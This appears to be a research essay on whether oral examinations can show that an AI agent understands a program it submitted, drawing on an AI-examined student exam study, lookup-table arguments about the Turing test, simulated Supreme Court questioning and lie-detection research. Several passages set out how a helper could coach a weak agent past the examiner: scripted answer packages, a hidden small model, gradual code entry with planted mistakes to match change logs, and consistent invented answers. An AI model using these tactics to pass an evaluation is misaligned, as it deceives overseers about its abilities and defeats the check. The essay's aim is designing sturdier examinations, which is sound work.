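The system prepared topics before each exercise opened, and the staff removed about 15% of them as unsuitable. Each topic specified a file, an aspect such as error handling, a difficulty and something to probe. One topic, for example, was to check whether the student's code would detect a failure to create a new process. During the examination, ordinary software used a separate seed for each sitting to offer the examiner a few topics. The examiner, a language model, chose one and turned it into a question about specific lines of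 the student's program. It could also ask what the program would do with a different input. If it found a flaw in the code, it could drop the topic and ask the student to explain the flaw.

In one published examination, the student's program contained a function that received a signal and did nothing with it. The examiner asked why the program printed its output outside that function. The student gave practical reasons but missed the main one, which is that printing inside such a function isn't safe. The examiner scored the answer 3 out of 5. A helper that had read the program could probably have predicted this question, because an empty function stands out.

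In another case, the system could check a student's answer against the fixed submission. The student couldn't explain a command that ends a loop in the script they had submitted. They claimed that the loop kept running, which the code contradicted, and then asked for a different question because they hadn't written that line. The system gave the student 69 points out of 100 and reported to the staff that it couldn't establish authorship. In a third case, the code showed strong signs of being written by AI, but the student explained it well and got 92.

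### What the scores were related to

Sarne and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the examination scores with other measures. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the students in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On the third exercise, the only one for which the whole class was due to take the examination, the correlation between the examination score and the quality of the student's code was −0.073, close enough to zero that the difference could easily be chance with 216 students. The correlation between the examination score and the student's average grade across the degree was 0.419 (95% confidence interval 0.294 to 0.523). Code quality was hardly related to average grade, with a correlation of 0.045.

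The examination therefore picked up something about the students that their code didn't show. It probably reflected more than their understanding of the particular program. Good students may write better explanations of anything, and students who typed more got higher scores. Controlling for answer length reduced the correlation with the average grade from 0.415 to 0.349 among the 213 students with complete data.

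One short examination is also a rough measure. Students' scores on two different exercises had a correlation of only 0.313. Part of the difference may be real, since a student can understand one program better than another.

Some students took the examination again on the same exercise, which is the closest a human can come to being restored. The last score was higher than the first in 45 of these 58 cases, and the median change was a gain of 11 points. But students often asked for another attempt because their first score was low, and an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one even if nothing has changed. They could also learn from the first attempt. Sarne and colleagues can't separate these effects. A restored AI agent couldn't learn between attempts, and the examiner could choose which agents to examine twice without looking at their first scores.

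### Whether students could predict the questions

The examinations often repeated topics. Those on the third exercise covered only 20 topics, while those on the other two covered 43 and 30. In the second half of each exercise's examinations, every student was asked about at least one topic that had come up with an earlier student. The most common topic appeared in 19% of the examinations on the first exercise and 31% of those on each of the others. Students examined later could have asked their friends which topics had come up.

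If later students learned the topics in advance, it didn't visibly help them. The correlation between how late a student took the examination and the score was −0.027 on the first exercise, −0.183 on the second and −0.097 on the third, so later students did no better, and on the second exercise they did slightly worse. This may be because students can't predict much about the exact question from its topic, since the question depends on their own code. But weaker students may also have put off the examination, which could hide a benefit from knowing the topics. Students who had handed in the third exercise but hadn't taken the examination when the researchers collected their data had a median average grade of 78.7, compared with 83.0 for those who had taken it.

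We can infer little about a strong helper from this result. A friend who remembers a topic is much less useful than a model that has read the student's program and written answers to hundreds of possible questions about it. The researchers didn't give anyone a set of answers like this or record how students prepared.

Sarne and colleagues argue that a student who gets a model to explain the code is studying it, and that a prepared explanation of what the code does is unlikely to cover questions about design choices and changed inputs. This seems right for a student who asks a model for a quick summary. But a helper that predicts those kinds of questions can also prepare answers to them. Ten answers for each of the 20 topics on the third exercise would total only 200. The helper could also look for flaws in the program, as the examiner does.

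The timetable would also have suited a helper. Students couldn't change their code after the deadline, but they had three weeks to book their examination and could keep preparing until they entered the room, so the submission was fixed long before the package. The AI examiner, by contrast, took a median of 28 seconds to assess an answer and ask the next question. An examiner can limit preparation by holding the examination soon after the deadline, or by making the submission and the package final at the same moment, which is much easier with an AI agent than with a student.

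It is also unclear how accurate the scores were, because no human examiners scored the same students. Two teaching assistants read samples of the answers and found the scores sound, but they didn't use a rating scheme or measure how often they agreed. Grading the same transcripts again gave nearly the same scores, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that it was accurate. Five students appealed their examination scores, and the staff upheld all five appeals. Appeals can reveal scores that are too low, but a student who passed without understanding the program has no reason to appeal.

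Researchers could measure how much a strong helper could achieve by giving a similar examination to AI agents that are too weak to explain the programs unaided. Half of the agents would get only the program, and the other half would also get a package from a model comparable to the examiner's. If both groups had the same examiner and pass mark, the difference in their pass rates would show how many false passes the package causes. The researchers could restore each agent and examine it under many different seeds, so they could get a precise answer without hundreds of programs.

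## Can prepared answers cover follow-up questions without real understanding?

Most oral examiners ask follow-up questions, so a helper has to prepare for whole conversations. If the examiner can choose among b questions at each of t turns, there are bᵗ possible conversations. With 20 questions and five turns, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million. A full script would contain about 3.37 million answers, one for every possible sequence of one to five questions.

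The helper may need far fewer. If the correct answer to each question is the same whatever came before it, 20 answers are enough for all 3.2 million conversations, because the agent can find the answer to the current question and ignore the rest of the conversation. The script has to grow only when the correct answer depends on earlier turns.

### Two follow-ups about the night shifts

Suppose the ward needs one qualified nurse every night of the week. Four nurses are qualified (Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev), and the program never schedules anyone for more than two nights in a row.

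The examiner asks why the program fills the night shifts first, and the agent replies that few nurses are qualified for nights. The examiner then asks how the program knows who is qualified. The correct answer is that it checks a list of qualified nurses, and this would be the same at any point in any conversation. So although the question builds on the agent's previous reply, it is an independent follow-up, and the helper needs only one answer for it.

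Suppose the examiner says that Cleo and Dev are ill this week and asks whether the ward can still cover every night. It can, if Ana works Monday, Tuesday, Friday and Saturday, and Ben works Wednesday, Thursday and Sunday. The examiner then adds that Ben is away from Tuesday to Thursday and asks again. The answer is now no, because Ana would have to work three nights in a row. If Cleo and Dev had been well when the examiner asked about Ben's absence, the answer would have been yes. The follow-up about Ben is dependent because its correct answer changes with what the examiner said earlier.

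An examiner can easily sound attentive while asking only independent follow-ups. It can pick a word from the agent's last answer and ask about the part of the program the word refers to. The helper could have predicted that question from the program alone.

The size of the script depends on how many earlier questions affect the correct answer. If the answer depends only on the current question and the one before it, the helper needs 20 answers for the first turn and 400 that cover all later turns. If the examiner keeps adding changes to the same week, the answer depends on all the changes so far, but usually not on their order. There are 21,699 ways to choose one to five of the 20 possible changes, which is still a lot, but far fewer than 3.2 million.

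Some of these combinations don't need their own answer. If the examiner combines an illness with a change to how the program prints the rota, the agent can give two prepared answers one after the other. A combination needs its own answer only when its changes interact, as the absences do because they all reduce the same small group of nurses. A helper that writes the program can limit such interactions by keeping the program's parts separate, which looks innocent because it is also good programming practice.

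The helper can skip unlikely conversations, but it still has to prepare many more answers when they depend on earlier questions. In the earlier example of 1,000 classes whose probability falls as 1/rank, preparing 100 answers gave the helper a 33% chance of covering three independent questions. If every answer instead depends on all the questions so far, and the probabilities of follow-ups are as uneven as those of first questions, the helper needs 100 answers for the first turn, 10,000 for the second and a million for the third to get the same 33% chance.

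Dependent questions are also harder on agents that understand their programs, because one mistake can make later answers wrong too. If a five-question examination allows one mistake, an agent that gets 5% of independent questions wrong fails about 2% of the time. If a mistake makes all later answers wrong, the same agent fails 19% of the time. The examiner can avoid most of these false fails by stating the correct answer before moving on. This barely helps an agent with a script, which still needs the entry for the next combination. The examiner should also ask for the rota itself rather than a yes-or-no answer, which an agent can guess correctly half the time.

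### A machine that stores every conversation

Philosophers know the full script as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched the objection in 1956, according to *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006). Ned Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

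Block points out that people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. He imagines programmers writing one sensible reply for each point in every such conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It could pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

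Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, except that the programmers can't hear the questions and, like a helper after the lock, can contribute only what they stored beforehand. He also notes that someone who speaks only English could seem to converse in Chinese by memorising replies.

If Block is right, answers alone can't completely rule out a script. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to him, argues that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That would help an examiner, which can usually see only the behaviour.

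Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that it could not fit in our universe. His argument starts with a machine that can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks k conversations at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them is below e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. So a machine that passes the three-quarters mark in a large random sample can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, including ones that nobody tried.

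A machine that relies on stored replies then runs out of space. Replies for the sampled conversations take up little room, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, and so does half that number. Shieber estimates the most any machine could store by assuming that each cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres wide can hold one bit. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits for the whole universe, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts exceeds 10²⁰⁰ at around 670 characters, which people speak in less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the number of plausible texts would exceed that at about 800 words.

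But the size of a lookup table may not settle whether it understands anything. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) calculates that a judge who mostly uses 10,000 common words and sends at most 85 words at a time has more than 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. He also describes an automatic procedure that could turn an intelligent program that runs for only an hour into such a table, step by step, without changing its replies. He sees no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent.

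McDermott takes a different view of a table of replies that people write by hand, arguing that the judge is still talking to those people, just with a longer delay. He imagines an actor who answers the judge live in the role of Aunt Bertha. Next, a crowd of actors records replies to every message the judge might send next. They work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded every possible conversation before the judge arrives. By the same reasoning, a helper that writes an answer the night before is itself taking the exam, with a delay of one night.

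*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation with a compact program that gives the same replies. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that we could explain the compact program only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that size makes the difference between having a mind and lacking one. He also sees little hope of proving with current mathematics that passing the test requires exponential resources, even if it does.

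### How much of this applies to a package

A package resembles Block's table in that the helper has to finish it before the questions begin, and it has to last only for an examination of limited length. The examiner's choices also have to be random and secret. Shieber compares a judge who keeps to topics the machine can handle to someone giving a "cooked demo", which convinces onlookers but proves nothing.

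However, Shieber's judge can ask about anything, while the hospital asks about only one program. If the examiner chooses among 20 dependent follow-ups at each turn, the possible conversations don't outnumber Shieber's 10²⁰⁰ bits until turn 154.

But the package has to fit into an agent, which has far less room than the universe. If it has room for 5,000 answers, as in the earlier example, a full script for 20 possible dependent questions per turn exceeds this on the third turn. On the fifth turn, 5,000 answers would cover at most 0.16% of the possible conversations. If these are all equally likely, an agent that relies on its script will almost certainly have no answer ready for that turn.

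But an agent that can search files during the examination could use all 3.37 million answers for five turns, which would take up less than three gigabytes and fit on a phone. Writing that many answers would limit the helper more than storing them. Two more turns would increase the script to about a terabyte, but an examiner that wants the script's size to matter would do better to restrict which files the agent can open.

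Shieber's argument also requires a separate entry for every conversation, which a program can often avoid. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given, while a program that stores the name needs only one. McDermott excludes this technique because he is discussing the full table, but a helper could use it. For example, the package could contain an answer with blanks for the names of the nurses who are ill.

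As long as the agent keeps to the script, its replies don't add branches either, because the helper has already written them. If the agent improvises, the examiner can ask about something the helper never wrote. An examiner might encourage this by asking for an example or a comparison, then basing the next question on the agent's answer.

Block's machine can only look things up, but the examinee that worries the hospital can also recognise a reworded question, fill in blanks and combine two answers. Passing a long examination whose questions depend on earlier answers is therefore good evidence that the agent isn't just using a plain table that fits in its memory, but much weaker evidence that it isn't using a package that can do more than look up answers.

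### Rules instead of answers

Levesque's *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* compares a table with something better in response to another well-known thought experiment, by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following instructions in a book, without understanding any Chinese. Some critics replied that Searle and the book together might understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

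Levesque objects that this depends on which book Searle memorises, since a good Chinese textbook would teach him the language. He proposes a simpler room, where a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums.

The room might contain Book A, a table with the sum for each of the 10²⁰⁰ possible lists. Someone using it would return correct sums without adding anything. But Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so nobody could build Book A. Part of it wouldn't help either, because a table of 10²⁰ sums, which he considers the limit of what people can build, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

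Book B is a pamphlet with a small table of the sums of any two digits and procedures for using it on longer numbers. The reader adds up the rightmost column of twenty digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column, and continues to the left. According to Levesque, a person who memorises Book B "actually learns how to add", even if they had never heard of addition.

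A helper can write a Book B for the ward's night shifts. Following it, the agent lists which qualified nurses are available on each of the seven nights. For each night in order, it chooses a nurse who hasn't worked both of the previous two nights. If there is none, it goes back and changes an earlier choice, and if every choice fails, it answers that the ward can't cover the week. These few lines give the right answer for any combination of illnesses and absences, including ones the helper never thought of. When Cleo and Dev are ill and Ben is away from Tuesday to Thursday, only Ana is available on three nights in a row, so the agent answers no.

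So a very small set of rules may cover dependent questions that would otherwise require a huge table. The rota program is an example, because a few hundred lines of code determine what happens in every possible week. An agent that can follow the code doesn't need the helper to write anything more about what the program does.

The procedure covers only whether the ward can staff its nights. It doesn't explain why the program improves a rota by swapping shifts instead of starting over. Levesque's example is unusually simple because a complete procedure for adding fits in a pamphlet. Nobody has such a procedure for every question about why a program is designed as it is, so a helper would have to combine several procedures with ordinary prepared answers. An examiner should therefore mix questions about changed weeks with questions about the design.

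The helper could also replace the procedures with a general explanation, for example that qualified nurses are the ward's scarcest resource, so any change that removes one affects the nights first. An explanation is even shorter and applies to more questions, but the agent has to reason from it, whereas a procedure only requires the agent to carry out steps reliably and a table requires almost nothing. If the agent is weak, the helper may not be able to make the package much smaller, because the agent couldn't use the result.

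The helper could get around this by including a small model trained to answer questions about this one program. The agent would pass each question to the small model and repeat its reply. In Levesque's room, we would probably not let the person phone a friend or use a calculator, though we would allow pencil and paper. The small model is clearly more like the friend than the pencil and paper, since it answers in place of the helper, which can't be reached during the examination. The examiner can prevent this by stopping the agent from running other models.

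That doesn't help if the helper trains the agent itself, because then there is no separate model to block. But for this program's purposes, an agent that can answer new questions after such training is no longer a weak examinee with a strong assistant.

### When the package has taught the examinee

An agent that applies the procedure to a new combination of absences works out an answer that nobody prepared for it. That counts as understanding the night shifts, at least while the agent has the package. The examiner can take the package away to find out whether the agent has learned the procedure or is only consulting it. The table shows the results we should expect for questions about the night shifts. A new question is one for which the helper wrote no answer.

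| What the agent has | Prepared question | Prepared question, package removed | New question | New question, package removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Memorised answers | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A written procedure | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A small model to consult | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A procedure it has learned | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

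Only an agent that has learned the procedure passes new questions without the package. An agent that has memorised the package's answers still has them after the package is taken away, and an agent with a small model can pass new questions without understanding anything if it keeps the package.

Removing the package is a harsh test for an AI agent, because a language model usually keeps what it learned from a text only while the text, or notes about it, remain in its input. Restoring the agent without the package therefore also erases whatever it had understood from the package, whereas a person who had studied the same pages overnight would remember some of them. It might be fairer to let the agent study the package and bring 500 words of its own notes. Those notes have room for about three prepared answers, so an agent that then handles dozens of new dependent questions must be working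 out most of the answers itself.

An agent may also have learned a procedure without knowing why it works. Levesque's example is a person who memorises Book B and can add without realising that the procedure is addition. The examiner can look for this by changing an assumption behind the procedure, much as the Bar-Ilan examiner could ask what a student's program would do with a different input. For example, it might say that the ward now needs two qualified nurses every night. An agent that knows what the steps are for can adapt them, while one that only follows them will keep choosing one nurse per night. The helper can add a rule for this change too, but only if it thinks of the change beforehand.

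There is probably no sharp line between consulting the package and understanding. An agent may need the package for the night shifts but not for the swaps. Or it may adapt the procedure to two nurses per night but fail when the ward also changes the length of its shifts. The hospital doesn't need a sharp line if it knows which changes the agent will have to handle.

If the hospital wants an agent that can maintain the program, coaching that produces such an agent is harmless and may even be welcome. The hospital can let the agent keep the package during the examination if the agent will also have it at work, but the hospital should then examine the two together and make sure it receives both. A list of prepared answers would soon be inadequate because the ward's rules will change.

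The agent's ability is also just as real even though a helper produced it. Block makes a similar point when he considers the objection that any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If the programmers equip a machine to learn and solve problems, he regards its intelligence as its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it.

But if the task was to work out the solution without help, passing the test still doesn't show that the agent did so. Similarly, the person who learned from Book B can add any list of numbers but didn't invent the method.

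The examiner could ask how the agent arrived at its solution. The agent might say that it started by filling the day shifts, but gave up on this approach when it left a Tuesday night without a qualified nurse. The examiner can write a program that does the same and confirm that it fails in this way, but still can't tell whether the agent tried the approach or only read about it in the package.

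## How well have real examiners' questions been predicted?

The coverage figures so far rest on assumed probabilities, and real questions may be easier or harder to predict. Lawyers have to guess what judges will ask, liars have to guess what interviewers will ask, and in 1994 a test-preparation company copied part of a major exam. The lawyers' case is the closest to the hospital's because language models tried to guess the judges' questions.

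### Predicting the questions of Supreme Court justices

When the US Supreme Court hears a case, each side's lawyer makes an opening statement and then answers questions from the nine justices. Lawyers prepare for this in moot courts, where other people play the justices. Clients with enough money can hire former judges to do this. Dale Ho, a civil rights lawyer who is now a judge, instead practised in front of a mirror, randomly turning over cards with likely questions on them.

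Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, tested whether language models could play the justices. They divided the transcripts of 62 cases into 168 sections. Each section begins with one lawyer's opening statement and averages 89 turns. They built eight simulators from five models. Five of the simulators were models instructed to speak as a particular justice. The other three were agents that could also search the documents filed in the case and look up each justice's past votes.

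To test how much the simulators could predict, the researchers picked 30 sections at random, and GPT-4o listed the legal issues in each real transcript. Each simulator saw only the facts of the case, the legal question and the opening statement. It wrote one question for each of the nine justices under each of three random seeds, or 27 questions per section. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged which of the listed issues these questions covered, using a broad standard that required a question to touch only some aspect of an issue and a narrow one that required it to address every part.

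Five of the eight simulators covered more than 60% of the issues on the broad standard, but the best covered only 41% on the narrow standard. (The paper's main text names gpt-oss-120b as the best, while its appendix names Qwen3-32B and the Gemini agent.) Results also varied between hearings. In about four of the 30 sections, even the best simulator covered only around half of the issues on the broad standard, while in some others it covered around 90%.

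The researchers also asked law students and graduate researchers which question in each pair was more realistic. The table compares the two measures. The win rate is the share of comparisons a simulator won, with ties counted as half.

| Simulator | Rank by issues covered (broad) | Win rate for realism |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, instructions only | 1 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions only | 2 | 49.3% |
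| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 3 | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 4 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 5 | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, agent | 6 | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, agent | 7 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 8 | 51.0% |
| The real justices | | 41.1% |

The simulators that sounded most like justices didn't cover the most issues, so a helper can't judge its predictions by how convincing they sound. The real justices' remarks won only 41% of their comparisons, partly because justices sometimes only comment on procedure. Access to the case documents didn't clearly improve coverage. The agents built on Gemini and gpt-oss-120b covered fewer issues than the same models did with instructions only.

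### An issue is not an answer

One of the cases was a dispute between a taxpayer and the US tax authority. GPT-4o's list for this case included the issue of whether decisions by the authority's appeals office are formal and binding, or informal and without later legal effect. One simulated question was why the taxpayer could not appeal part of such a decision to the Tax Court. The judging model counted this question as a match on the broad standard, because whether someone can appeal a decision relates to its legal effect. It didn't count the question as a match on the narrow standard, because the question was about the court's jurisdiction.

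A lawyer who had prepared only for the simulated question would have had an answer about jurisdiction, which wouldn't have helped much if a justice had asked whether the decision would bind the authority in later years. The hospital's examiner can likewise ask a question about the rota program's night shifts other than the one predicted, and the two questions may need different answers.

So neither standard measures coverage in the sense of having an answer that works. The broad standard is too generous, as the tax case shows. The narrow standard is probably too strict, because a justice often asks about only one part of an issue, and an answer about that part would be enough. For a good simulator, true coverage may be between 41% and a little over 60%. If three independent questions were spread evenly over the issues, a lawyer would have answers to all three 7% of the time at 41% coverage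 and 22% of the time at 60%.

The human annotators noticed that gpt-oss-120b frequently mixed up which side the lawyer represented. Even when one of its questions matched the right issue, an answer prepared for that question might argue the other side's case.

The simulators also asked a narrower range of questions than the justices. Zhang and colleagues sorted all the questions by type in three ways, and each time the simulators' questions fell mostly into one or two types. In the sorting by purpose, most of them criticised the lawyer's position or explored its implications for future cases. In the sorting based on a law school's guide to oral argument, most of them asked how far a precedent or legal principle reaches. The justices also ask about facts in the record, invite lawyers to concede a point, and raise the effects on society. Some of the types the simulators missed, such as jokes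 and remarks meant for another justice, don't matter for preparation. But a request to concede a point needs a different answer from a criticism of the same point, and a lawyer who has practised only with criticism may concede too much.

The simulators were even worse at reacting to bad answers. The researchers inserted replies in which a lawyer conceded a large part of their own argument, which a real justice would surely notice, but the simulators challenged these concessions less than 10% of the time. A helper that uses such a simulator to practise follow-up questions will therefore get a poor idea of how an examiner responds to a mistake, and weak examinees need that preparation most.

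### Could a strong helper do better?

Some features of the study probably make the simulators look better than they were. The researchers told GPT-4o to list every issue "raised or discussed" in a section, and each section includes the opening statement. Some of the issues may therefore have come from the lawyer, in a text that the simulators had read. In addition, gpt-oss-120b judged the matches for all the simulators, including its own, and came first. (GPT-4o wrote the list of issues and came last, so writing the list gave it no visible advantage.)

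The study also has no baseline for issue coverage, so we can't tell whether 60% is impressive or easy to reach. We don't know how many issues an experienced lawyer would have predicted from the same opening statement, or how many would have matched questions written for a different case about the same law.

However, a helper can make thousands of attempts rather than 27. The simulators that worked from instructions alone hadn't read the written arguments that both sides file before a hearing, which usually show what the dispute is about. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are much stronger. So these figures are more useful for showing what is hard to predict than for setting a limit on what a helper can achieve.

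Researchers could use the same transcripts to measure coverage directly, by grading prepared answers against the justices' real questions.

### Liars and questions they didn't expect

Psychologists have studied surprising questions as a way to catch liars. A liar who has rehearsed a story is like an examinee with a package, but the liars in these experiments had no AI helper and often had only a few minutes to prepare.

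In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) interviewed the members of each pair separately about a lunch the two said they had eaten together in a restaurant. Some pairs were lying. The interviewer began with questions that the liars could expect, such as what they had done in the restaurant, and then asked about space and time, for example where the two had sat in relation to the front door. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, the liars' accounts were less consistent with each other than those of honest pairs, but only on the questions about space and time.

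The researchers could classify up to 80% of pairs correctly from how well each pair's answers agreed. According to Bennett & Bennett (2009), a law firm's blog, the spatial questions identified 80% of the lying pairs and 60% of the honest ones, and the drawings identified 75% of the lying pairs and 80% of the honest ones. The false-pass rate *a* and the false-fail rate *b* were therefore 20% and 40% for the spatial questions, and 25% and 20% for the drawings. The sum *a* + *b* is 60% for the spatial questions and 45% for the drawings, both well below the 100% expected from an examiner who guesses.

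The hospital could question two copies of an agent separately in the same way, but their agreement would mean less. Two people who have to invent a table in a restaurant will often invent different ones, while copies of a language model may well invent the same one, since models tend to repeat themselves.

### When surprise didn't help

Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether interviewers could use surprising questions to spot liars during the interview. Sixty students walked across a campus to fetch boxes from another building. Another sixty received the same instructions and a map but, instead of going, had five minutes to prepare a convincing story. Ten doctoral students then interviewed twelve people each without knowing who was lying.

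Every interview started with the same five general questions. The last five were either also general, about how the person had planned the task, or about space and time (for example, where the boxes were in relation to the door). The table shows the interviewers' decisions as false passes and false fails. Each row covers 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers.

| Last five questions | Liars believed (*a*) | Truth-tellers disbelieved (*b*) | *a* + *b* |
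|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | 25% | 1.05 |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Space and time | 45% | 25% | 0.70 |

The interviewers did no better than chance with general or planning questions. They were right in 65% of the interviews about space and time, but with 40 interviews the difference from chance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of question either.

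The interviewees' own ratings may explain part of this. On a scale from 1 (completely expected) to 7 (completely unexpected), they rated the general questions 4.1 on average and the others 5.4. So the liars hadn't really foreseen the general questions, and the others surprised them only somewhat more. Everyone also found the unexpected questions harder. Liars found the interviews more demanding than truth-tellers did, but the gap was about the same for every kind of question.

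In a second experiment, other people read the transcripts and judged the interviews with unexpected questions more accurately, especially when those questions were about space and time. The answers may have contained useful signs that were hard to notice while running the interview. This difficulty matters less in an AI examination, where a separate model can grade the full transcript afterwards.

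Other studies found no benefit from unexpected questions. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (2019), liars planned to put a virus on a computer and truth-tellers planned to install a presentation program, but an accomplice of the researchers stopped and questioned them first. The liars' answers were as plausible and detailed as the truth-tellers', even to unexpected questions. The same paper describes earlier experiments by Warmelink and colleagues and by Sooniste and colleagues, in which liars and truth-tellers did differ on unexpected questions but not on expected ones. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), adults who watched children answer unexpected questions were no better at spotting lies than adults who watched them answer expected ones, and overall accuracy was 57%.

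In meta-analyses, interview techniques that make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, improve lie detection modestly. Parkhouse and Ormerod cite one meta-analysis in which these techniques led to 71% correct classifications, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that this average mixed human judgments with statistical analyses of transcripts. When they separated the two, humans were right 62% of the time and the statistical methods 78%. In *Verbal Lie Detection*, Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022) report a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which human judges were right 60% of the time with such techniques and 48% without. Judges who knew which signs to look for reached 76%, and the others only 52%, so what a judge knows seems to matter at least as much as the questions do. These averages cover several techniques, such as having people tell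 their story backwards, so they don't show how much unexpected questions contribute on their own.

The airport trial has the same limitation. *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports a double-blind field trial of a new interview for airport passengers. Security staff checked passengers' accounts of themselves instead of watching for suspicious behaviour such as sweating. Unexpected questions are one of the method's six principles, so a success for the method can't be credited to them alone. Parkhouse and Ormerod call it arguably one of the most successful practical methods for detecting deception. But Ormerod helped to develop it, and he and Dando market products based on it through a company, so independent trials would be useful.

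### What a helper would change

In their 2022 review, Vrij and colleagues explain that unexpected questions should work because liars prepare answers to likely questions but can never know which ones the interviewer will ask. A strong helper undermines this assumption because it can read the same research as the interviewer. CREST's *Unexpected Question Guide*, written for investigators, contains examples of good and bad questions and has an open licence. A model that has read the guide will very likely anticipate a question about the position of the boxes, which a liar with five minutes and a map probably won't.

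The review also suggests that coaching could remove some signs of lying without predicting any questions. Liars usually give fewer details than truth-tellers, and in one experiment they did so even though they didn't need to invent any. Everyone carried out the same mission, and the liars had to lie only about the reason for it, which the interviewers didn't ask about. The liars apparently wanted to keep their stories simple. A helper can correct this by telling them to say more. An AI agent may not need the instruction, since language models rarely give too little detail.

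If the examinee lacks the facts, advice about style doesn't help, and the helper has to supply them. In the restaurant experiment, the helper would have had to tell both liars where to say they sat, which is easy if it thinks of the question. It could make up the answer, as long as it told both liars the same thing. Making up an answer about the rota program is riskier, because the examiner can check it against the code.

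Lie detection also differs from an understanding test in how a slow answer should be interpreted. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* (2024) describes questions for people who may be using a false identity. A liar may have memorised the address on a false identity card without thinking about whether Venice is the main city of that region. An honest resident knows at once, but the liar has to work it out, and the delay can reveal the lie. In an understanding test, the examiner hopes the agent can work out answers nobody gave it. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat a pause as a bad sign, and results from lie detection apply more directly to whether the agent wrote its program than to whether it understands the program.

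### Holding back evidence

Interviewers can also withhold what they know until the other person has committed to an account. Suppose the police have a video of a suspect collecting a package from a station locker. In a method called Strategic Use of Evidence, the interviewer first lets the suspect talk freely, then says only that somebody saw the suspect at the station recently, and reveals the video last. A guilty suspect tends to leave out the station, then admit to having been there, then need an innocent reason for the package. An innocent person who had been there would usually have mentioned it at the start.

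The suspect has to decide what to admit before knowing what evidence the interviewer has, much as a cheating smart card has to commit before it receives the challenge. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) describes experiments in which one group commits a mock crime, another does something similar but legal, and interviewers confront them with the evidence at different times. The paper calls this method by far the most promising of those that rely on human judgment, though too laborious for checking every passenger at an airport.

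In a meta-analysis of eight such studies, which Vrij and colleagues cite in their review, truth-tellers' statements fitted the evidence better than liars' did, by 1.06 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen truth-teller's statement fits the evidence better than a randomly chosen liar's about 77% of the time. The effect is much larger than for techniques that don't compare statements with evidence. However, most of the research comes from a few laboratories, and the experimenters gave the interviewer useful evidence, which a real investigator may lack.

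The hospital could use this method to check who wrote the program. An agent that received its program from a helper may be able to describe a failed first draft, because the package described one. If the agent was supposed to work on the hospital's computer, the hospital may have a log of every change to the program's file. The examiner should ask how the program developed before mentioning the log, because an agent that sees the log first can say that it worked out the whole program before writing it down. If the agent instead describes two days of false starts and the log shows the finished program arriving in one piece, the agent must explain the contradiction.

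A careful helper would have the agent enter the program gradually, with some believable mistakes. That takes more work, and the helper must guess which records the hospital keeps. An honest agent's account could also contradict the log if the agent no longer has its early drafts in memory, so the examiner has to allow for that.

### Copying an exam's questions

A helper can collect questions from people who have already taken the exam instead of predicting them. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use to select graduate students, became vulnerable to this when it moved to computers. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the paper version ran four times a year with new questions each time, while the computer version ran almost every day and reused its questions. "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," said Nancy Cole, the president of the Educational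 Testing Service (ETS), which produced the exam.

Motz (1997), the judge's opinion in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*, describes how the test-preparation company Kaplan copied questions from a computer exam run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which then sued. The exam chose each question based on the previous answers, and in theory no two people would get the same test. In May 1994, ETS told a New York State Senate committee that the exam was secure because it used many pools of questions at once. In fact, it used a single pool from November 1993 until the beginning of October 1994, when it switched to another.

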